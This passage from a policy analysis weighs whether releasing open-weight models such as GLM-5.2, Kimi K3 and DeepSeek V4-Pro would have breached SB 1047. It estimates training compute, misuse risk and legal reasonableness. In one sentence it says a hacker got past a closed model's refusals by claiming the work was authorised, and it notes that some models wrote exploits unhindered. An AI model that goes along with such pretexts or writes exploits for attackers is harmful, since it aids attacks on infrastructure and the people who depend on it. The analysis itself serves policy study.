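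The offer is credit for OpenAI's own products, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) points out, so it costs the company less than $1 billion in cash. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. If they alone split the credit equally, each would get $20,000, which is a lot of computing for a small utility. The training and technical support may matter more. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI gave affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits and technical help, and their teams developed patches and confirmed the fixes while the systems kept running. OpenAI hasn't said how many organisations are in the first group of its new water and public-sector pilot.

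OpenAI has also promised to approve every verified government body for Blue at half price. This is close to the wide vetted access that would make open weights less necessary, at least for governments. But the subsidy lasts six months, after which a utility that depends on it will have to pay full price, persuade OpenAI to renew the subsidy, or switch to something else.

### Which defenders would lose most

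Small utilities would probably lose little directly if developers withheld the weights of stronger models. They rarely run such models themselves, and they gain more from suppliers that fix their products and from programmes that provide people as well as computing. Large software companies would also lose little, since Anthropic and OpenAI give them access first.

Withholding weights would most hurt organisations that cannot send their data to an outside service, such as operators of isolated control networks. Even if a provider vetted and approved them, they could use the model only if it were installed on their own premises. The provider would have to give them the weights under contract, and each extra copy increases the risk of a leak. The few organisations with the strictest requirements could perhaps protect their copies adequately, but thousands of local hospitals and utilities could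 not.

Foreign defenders would lose nearly as much. They can join Glasswing, and OpenAI plans to extend its subsidies to partner countries, but the June order showed that Washington can cut off their access overnight. Independent researchers find it harder than companies to prove to a provider that their work is authorised. OpenAI accepts individuals, so vetting could serve many of these researchers if approval is quick and somebody reviews unfair rejections.

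Wider vetted access could therefore make up for most of what defenders lose through refusals and cost, and some of what they lose in privacy, but it cannot give them a copy that nobody can switch off. Older open weights partly fill that gap, because defenders who have GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3 can keep using them whatever happens to later models. Those models may be good enough for reading logs or checking a suspected flaw. Defenders would be worse off when searching for new flaws, because a hostile state could examine the same software with a stronger closed model of its own.

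## Whether released models would have met the SB 1047 threshold

SB 1047 would probably not have stopped the release of Llama 3.1 405B, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, however good they were at hacking, because all five seem to fall below the bill's size limits. The most likely violation is a hypothetical release, in April 2026, of weights as capable as Claude Mythos Preview.

The table applies the bill's seven conditions as if the law had been in force at each release. Conditions 2 to 6 are judged by what the developer could reasonably have expected at the time, since it had to forecast the risk. Penalties would have applied only to violations from 2026 onwards, so the first two rows test the bill's wording, not anyone's actual liability.

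| Model and release | 1. Large enough | 2 and 3. Attack on infrastructure, $500 million of damage | 4. Attacks or gives precise instructions | 5. Materially enables the harm | 6. No exclusion applies | 7. Unreasonable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | No | Very unlikely | Rarely | No | Doubtful | No |
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | No | Very unlikely | Sometimes | No | Doubtful | No |
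| DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | No | Unlikely | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | No |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Almost certainly not | Unlikely | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Probably not |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Probably not | Unlikely | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Probably not |
| Weights equal to Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Probably, if Anthropic trained them | Possible | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |

### Training compute and cost

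The bill covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. Developers rarely publish either figure, but outsiders can estimate the number of operations. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter the model uses on that token. In most recent large models, these "activated" parameters are only a small part of the total.

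According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. The summary published with the weights, *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence*, lists more than 32 trillion training tokens. Multiplying 6 by 49 billion by 32 trillion gives about 9.4 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the bill's threshold.

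Moonshot AI does not appear to have published how many tokens it used to train Kimi K3. The model activates 104 billion parameters, according to Moonshot's *Kimi K3*, so it would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that an earlier Moonshot model used 15.5 trillion. If K3 used as many tokens as V4-Pro, its first stage of training took about 2 × 10^25 operations.

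Post-training would add to K3's computing total. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, genaiassembling's summary of Moonshot's report, mentions 51.2 million isolated test environments and nine "teacher" models whose skills Moonshot combined in K3. The bill does not specify whether the teachers' training would count. Even if it counted, post-training would have had to use four times as much computing as the first stage to push K3 over the limit, which is possible but unlikely.

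The figures for GLM-5.2 come from weaker sources. gmagazine gives it 744 billion parameters, and TechRounder reports 28.5 trillion training tokens, apparently for the earlier GLM-5. With that much data, GLM-5.2 would have reached the threshold only if it activated about 585 billion parameters per token, nearly 80% of its total. By comparison, K3 activates less than 4% of its parameters.

The two older models were also trained with less compute than the threshold of 10^26 operations. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 operations for Llama 3.1 405B. This is consistent with Epoch AI's records, which list xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model above 10^26. OpenAI reported using 2.1 million Nvidia H100 chip-hours for gpt-oss-120b, which would amount to at most about 1.5 × 10^25 operations at top speed.

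| Model | Operations | Share of the 10^26 limit | Rough cost of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% | $62 million to $93 million |
| gpt-oss-120b | At most 1.5 × 10^25 | At most 15% | $4 million to $6 million |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | About 0.9 × 10^25 | 9% | $13 million to $20 million |
| GLM-5.2, if it activates 100 billion parameters | 1.7 × 10^25 | 17% | $24 million to $36 million |
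| Kimi K3, if it used 32 trillion tokens | 2 × 10^25 | 20% | $28 million to $42 million |

The costs assume that an H100 rents for $2 to $3 an hour. For the last three models, they also assume that the chips ran at 40% of their top speed, and they leave out post-training. Llama is the closest to the $100 million limit and could have exceeded it at the higher rental prices of early 2024, but a covered model had to exceed both the cost limit and the compute limit.

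Mythos Preview is harder to place because Anthropic has not published its size. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) repeats a rumour that the model has 10 trillion parameters. If the rumour is true and Mythos activates the same share of its parameters as K3, its training would have passed 10^26 operations after about 45 trillion tokens, when the computing would have cost roughly $140 million to $210 million on the same assumptions. SB 1047 would probably have covered Mythos, though the rumour is poor evidence of the model's size.

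A rival could reach the same cyber skills with a much smaller model. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which beat K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's exploit test, activates only 8 or 16 billion parameters, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Even at 16 billion, it would need more than 1,000 trillion training tokens to reach SB 1047's threshold. Training is also becoming more efficient, so more capable models fall below a fixed threshold every year. genaiassembling reports that K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's.

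Legislators dropped a provision that would have partly solved this problem. The March 2024 draft, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 operations. K3 would almost certainly have qualified, since it is far more capable than Grok-3, and V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 probably would have too. That draft would have made their developers assess the danger, which the final bill did not require.

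### How far California could reach a developer in China

California would have had trouble enforcing a broader definition of a covered model against DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, which are Chinese companies. The Legislature defined a developer as any company or other non-governmental "person" that trains a covered model, wherever it is based.

Under the US Constitution, a California court can hear a case against a foreign company only if the company has deliberately dealt with the state and the case arises from or relates to those dealings. Selling access to Californian customers would normally be enough. Posting a free file that anyone can download is a weaker connection. However, a federal appeals court made such cases easier in 2025, when it held in *Briskin v. Shopify* that an online company can face a lawsuit in California over its dealings with a Californian's device even if it does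 not single out the state.

Chinese developers have some connections with California. Fortune (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, an AI company in San Francisco, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model. If Moonshot sold Thinking Machines access to Kimi K2.5, California's case would be stronger than if Thinking Machines had only downloaded the weights.

Collecting a penalty would be harder than winning the case. Courts generally refuse to enforce another country's civil penalties, and a Chinese court would have no obvious reason to make an exception. California could try to seize the developer's money or property in the United States, including payments owed by American customers. It could make an American affiliate pay only if the companies had deliberately and unreasonably arranged their structure to avoid liability. The maximum penalty for a first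 violation, for a model just over the size limits, would be about $10 million, a small sum for Moonshot, which raised $2 billion in May 2026.

The state could also ask a court to order the developer to stop offering the weights. Hugging Face, an American company, might remove its copy, but the bill placed no duty on websites that host models, and copies on Chinese sites would remain. California's practical power over a Chinese developer therefore depends on how much the developer values its American business, and would be small if the developer only publishes weights.

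### What attackers would have used instead

Withholding a model prevents an attack only if the attacker has no adequate replacement. The Cairn operations are the best evidence of how easy it can be to replace a model. The attackers used GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro in the same harness within a few weeks. If Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.2, the attackers could have run more of the operations with DeepSeek, perhaps with a lower success rate.

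Hackers can also carry out simple attacks without closed models. Uren thinks the hacker in Addis Ababa, who used models from Anthropic and OpenAI, could now get the same automation by running Qwen 3.6 on his own machine. Conversely, a hacker without Qwen could try telling a closed model that the work was authorised, as this one did.

K3's safeguards did not block exploit writing or attacks, so keeping its weights private would have helped only if Moonshot had also monitored its service and closed abusers' accounts. Withholding weights also would not stop attackers who need no model, such as those who used stolen passwords against Colonial Pipeline and Change Healthcare.

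Police action against criminal software gives a rough idea of how long a disruption lasts. According to Uren, police disrupted the Bumblebee malware in May 2024, but it was back by October. SystemBC returned within three months and DanaBot within six. When police took down other tools, criminals moved to Rhadamanthys until police disrupted that too. The security company Proofpoint found that criminals had to spend time and effort adapting their attacks after each disruption. Switching models inside a harness is probably easier, because the harness already does most of the adapting.

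#### How long withholding one model would help

Withholding a model delays attackers at most until another developer publishes an equally capable one, which they can use for the same attacks. Park (2026), in *Chinese Open-Weight Frontier Compresses*, counted four frontier open-weight releases from Chinese developers between 27 July and 25 August 2026. K3 led on exploit writing for about a month before Z.ai published the stronger GLM-5.3.

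The delay could be somewhat longer if developers learn from each other's releases. Moonshot built several of K3's components on methods that DeepSeek had published. A developer that withheld both its weights and its methods might also delay the next model of equal capability. It would lose that advantage if it published the methods and withheld only the weights.

An attacker who wants the best available help will choose the most capable open model, so the second-best adds much less risk. The main exception is when a weaker model is cheaper. Fortune lists K3 at $15 per million output tokens, GLM-5.2 at $4.40 and DeepSeek V4 at $0.87. A gang that wants to guess passwords at thousands of companies may prefer V4 even if K3 is better, because it can make about 17 times as many attempts for the same money. Lebovic's test of V4-Pro with GLM-5.1 showed that models can also complement each other.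 These advantages justify attributing some of the risk to a cheaper or different model, but usually only a small share.

None of the five released models still leads other large open-weight models in general capability. Artificial Analysis' *大規模オープンウェイトAIモデルの比較(>150B)* puts Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent's Hy4 first, followed by DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3.

### The probability that one release adds

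A simple formula combines these points:

added probability = 1 − exp(−r × (u − 1) × s × T)

In this formula, r is the yearly rate of attacks that would meet the bill's threshold without AI, and u is the factor by which AI multiplies that rate. All AI models together therefore add r × (u − 1) attacks a year. s is the share of that increase that depends on this one release, and T is the time in years until an equal model appears. The exponential converts the expected number of extra attacks into the chance of at least one, assuming attacks happen independently.

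The estimate that best matches SB 1047 is one attack every five years (r = 0.2). If AI doubles that rate (u = 2), a quarter of the increase depends on this model (s = 0.25), and an equally capable model arrives after six months (T = 0.5), then the expected number of extra attacks is 0.2 × 1 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.025. The added probability of an attack is therefore about 2.5%. All these inputs are illustrative, and only r is based on a count of real attacks, of which there were two.

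The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Low value | Added probability | High value | Added probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r, attacks per year without AI | 0.025 | 0.3% | 0.7 | 8.4% |
| u, multiplier from AI | 1.1 | 0.25% | 10 | 20% |
| s, this model's share | 0.02 | 0.2% | 1 | 9.5% |
| T, delay | 1 month | 0.4% | 1 year | 4.9% |

The multiplier u matters most, because nobody has measured it and it has no upper limit. In Murray and colleagues' study, estimates from simulated experts implied that a model able to solve every test task would nearly double the number of ransomware groups attacking small businesses. That would support a figure near 2 if attacks on large infrastructure grew by the same factor, but those attacks need different skills and motives. The record since September 2026 hardly narrows the range, because even if u were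 10, there would be a 61% chance of no qualifying attack in three months.

Once u is fixed, s and T determine which releases matter. The inputs below are again guesses, based on each model's test results and what else attackers could download when it came out.

| Model | u | s | T | Added probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.05 | 0.25 | 6 months | 0.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.1 | 0.1 | 3 months | 0.05% |
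| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2 | 0.1 | 2 months | 0.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 | 0.25 | 6 weeks | 0.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 month | 0.4% |
| Weights equal to Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 | 0.8 | 5 months | 12.5% |

Even if K3 had caused the whole increase during its month in the lead, it would have added only 1.7%. The Mythos figure is much higher because attackers had no comparable open-weight model in April. That figure assumes a five-month delay, ending with the release of GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits. General capability may take longer to match. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would equal Mythos Preview on a broad index in March 2027, with a 90% range from late December to mid-June. An 11-month delay would raise the added probability to about 25%.

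The formula treats each release separately, which makes every release look less harmful. If a rule had stopped all developers from publishing models with these skills for a year, s and T would both be 1. With u = 2, the rule would have reduced the chance of at least one extra attack by 18 percentage points. A developer acting alone can prevent only its own small share, which is an argument for a common rule over voluntary restraint. But California could not have imposed one on the Chinese companies that publish most of these models.

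### Whether such a risk is unreasonable

SB 1047 set no percentage at which a risk becomes unreasonable, so a court would probably have borrowed from the law of negligence. California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of "ordinary care", as the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted. In 1947 the federal judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for negligence, under which a defendant is negligent if they failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. California courts do not apply his formula mechanically, but they weigh similar factors.

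In the example with a 2.5% probability, the expected loss is about $12 million if the attack does exactly $500 million of damage. Attacks above the threshold can do much more damage than that. If the average were $3 billion, close to UnitedHealth's loss from the Change Healthcare attack, the expected loss would be about $74 million.

The precaution is to keep the weights private until an equal model appears. Its cost and the risk it avoids both grow roughly in proportion to the length of the delay, so they can be compared per month. With the inputs above, publishing the weights of GLM-5.2 or K3 added about $2 million to $12 million of expected loss for each month that the model led. Publishing Mythos Preview's weights would have added about $13 million to $80 million a month.

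If Moonshot had withheld K3's weights, it could still have sold access to the model at $15 per million tokens, less than a third of the $50 that Anthropic charged for Fable. Withholding them would have harmed people who need to run a model privately, alter it, or keep it when the supplier withdraws it. If 2,000 organisations each gained $5,000 a month from having the weights, the total would be $10 million, near the top of the range for expected loss. Those figures seem modest for the best open-weight model in the world, so publishing K3 was probably reasonable, though not by a wide margin.

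Defenders also use open weights to prevent attacks, and the same inputs can be used to calculate how much prevention would offset the added risk. With the model published, the yearly rate of qualifying attacks is r × u. The model itself contributes r × (u − 1) × s, which is a fraction (u − 1) × s / u of the total. To offset this, defenders would have to prevent that fraction of the attacks by using the weights in ways they could not replace with an account. The fraction is one in eight for GLM-5.2 and K3, and one in twenty for V4-Pro. It would be 53% for Mythos Preview's weights.

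Preventing one in eight such attacks would be hard, because the central suppliers whose failure would do the most damage can usually get vetted access to closed models, and small utilities rarely run a model themselves. Defensive use would probably offset part of the risk from K3 and add to its other benefits. Preventing more than half of the attacks is much less plausible, particularly in the first months after the release of Mythos's weights, when most organisations would still have been working out how to run them.

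### Arguments for the opposite verdicts

#### DeepSeek V4-Pro

One could argue that V4-Pro met the threshold by reading "series" broadly, so that attacks count together if they share a model. CrowdStrike told reporters that Vapor Panda had compromised about 140 organisations, mostly with DeepSeek. The targets included telecommunications and nuclear companies. If each breach cost $4.99 million, IBM's average, the total would be about $700 million.

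But CrowdStrike confirmed only nine of those breaches, which would cost $45 million at the same average, and it did not name V4-Pro as the model. The bill requires that a target's failure would have a debilitating effect in California, and many of the targets were foreign ministries and other bodies that do not meet this test. The group also took information without stopping any service. Stronger open-weight models and a cheaper model in the same family as V4-Pro were available, so V4-Pro seems not to meet the threshold even if a court accepted the broad reading.

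#### GLM-5.2

Attackers chose GLM-5.2 for 13 of the 25 Cairn operations, which is stronger evidence of preference than there is for any other model here. It was the most capable open-weight model AISI had tested, and it worked for hours from a one-line goal. Z.ai could have foreseen this kind of use in June, and a court might decide that a developer fails to take reasonable care by publishing such a model with weak safeguards.

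Those facts make misuse foreseeable, but not $500 million of damage to infrastructure. The Cairn attackers mostly exploited weak passwords and old flaws, and GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through AISI's simulated company network. Carelessness alone would also not be enough, since the release rule applied only if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 against an intruder counts in Z.ai's favour.

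#### Kimi K3

K3 is a closer case. The British and American institutes, quoted in The Decoder, concluded that it could autonomously attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had network access. Many hospitals and utilities fit that description. A prosecutor could argue that, even without advanced exploits, a gang could use K3 to encrypt the systems of hundreds of small organisations and cause $500 million in losses. K3's weak exploit score is also uncertain, since *Sovereign by necessity?* points out that it comes from one benchmark with a wide margin of error.

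On that argument, u could be well above 2 for attacks on small organisations. But the gang would still need a way into each network, and K3 finished the simulated attack only once in ten attempts, even with nobody defending the network. To reach the threshold, about 100 breaches at IBM's average cost would have to hit critical infrastructure and count as one series. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models could already do much of the same work, and a stronger replacement arrived within weeks. If K3 had come out a year earlier, with no similar open-weight model available, it might well have failed the test.

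#### Weights equal to Mythos Preview

One could also conclude that publishing would have been reasonable. No known infrastructure disaster followed GLM-5.3's release, which fits Lambert's claim that the world would have been "more or less fine." The cost of running the model, which he guessed at $10,000 a day, would also have kept it from many small criminals. If that cost held u at 1.5 instead of 3, the added probability would fall from 12.5% to about 3%.

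In April, however, Anthropic could not have known that the damage would stay limited. Mythos Preview could already complete AISI's simulated attacks on a company network and an industrial control system, though not every time. Software makers had barely begun to use it to find flaws in their own products. Waiting a few months would have done most users little harm, because nobody relied on the weights yet. Releasing the weights in April would therefore probably have been an unreasonable risk, even though it most likely would not have led to an attack of that size.

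Releasing the same weights would be much easier to defend in December 2026. Attackers can already download GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and if Mythos Preview therefore has a share of only 0.1 and a lead of one month, the added probability falls to about 0.3%. Anthropic could also cite the bill's exclusion for public information. The exclusion bars only covered models as public sources, so an exploit that an ordinary person could get from K3.1 Pro would count as available elsewhere. This defence would be weaker for whole attacks, where Mythos Preview may still be ahead and the harm comes from the model's actions rather than the information it provides.
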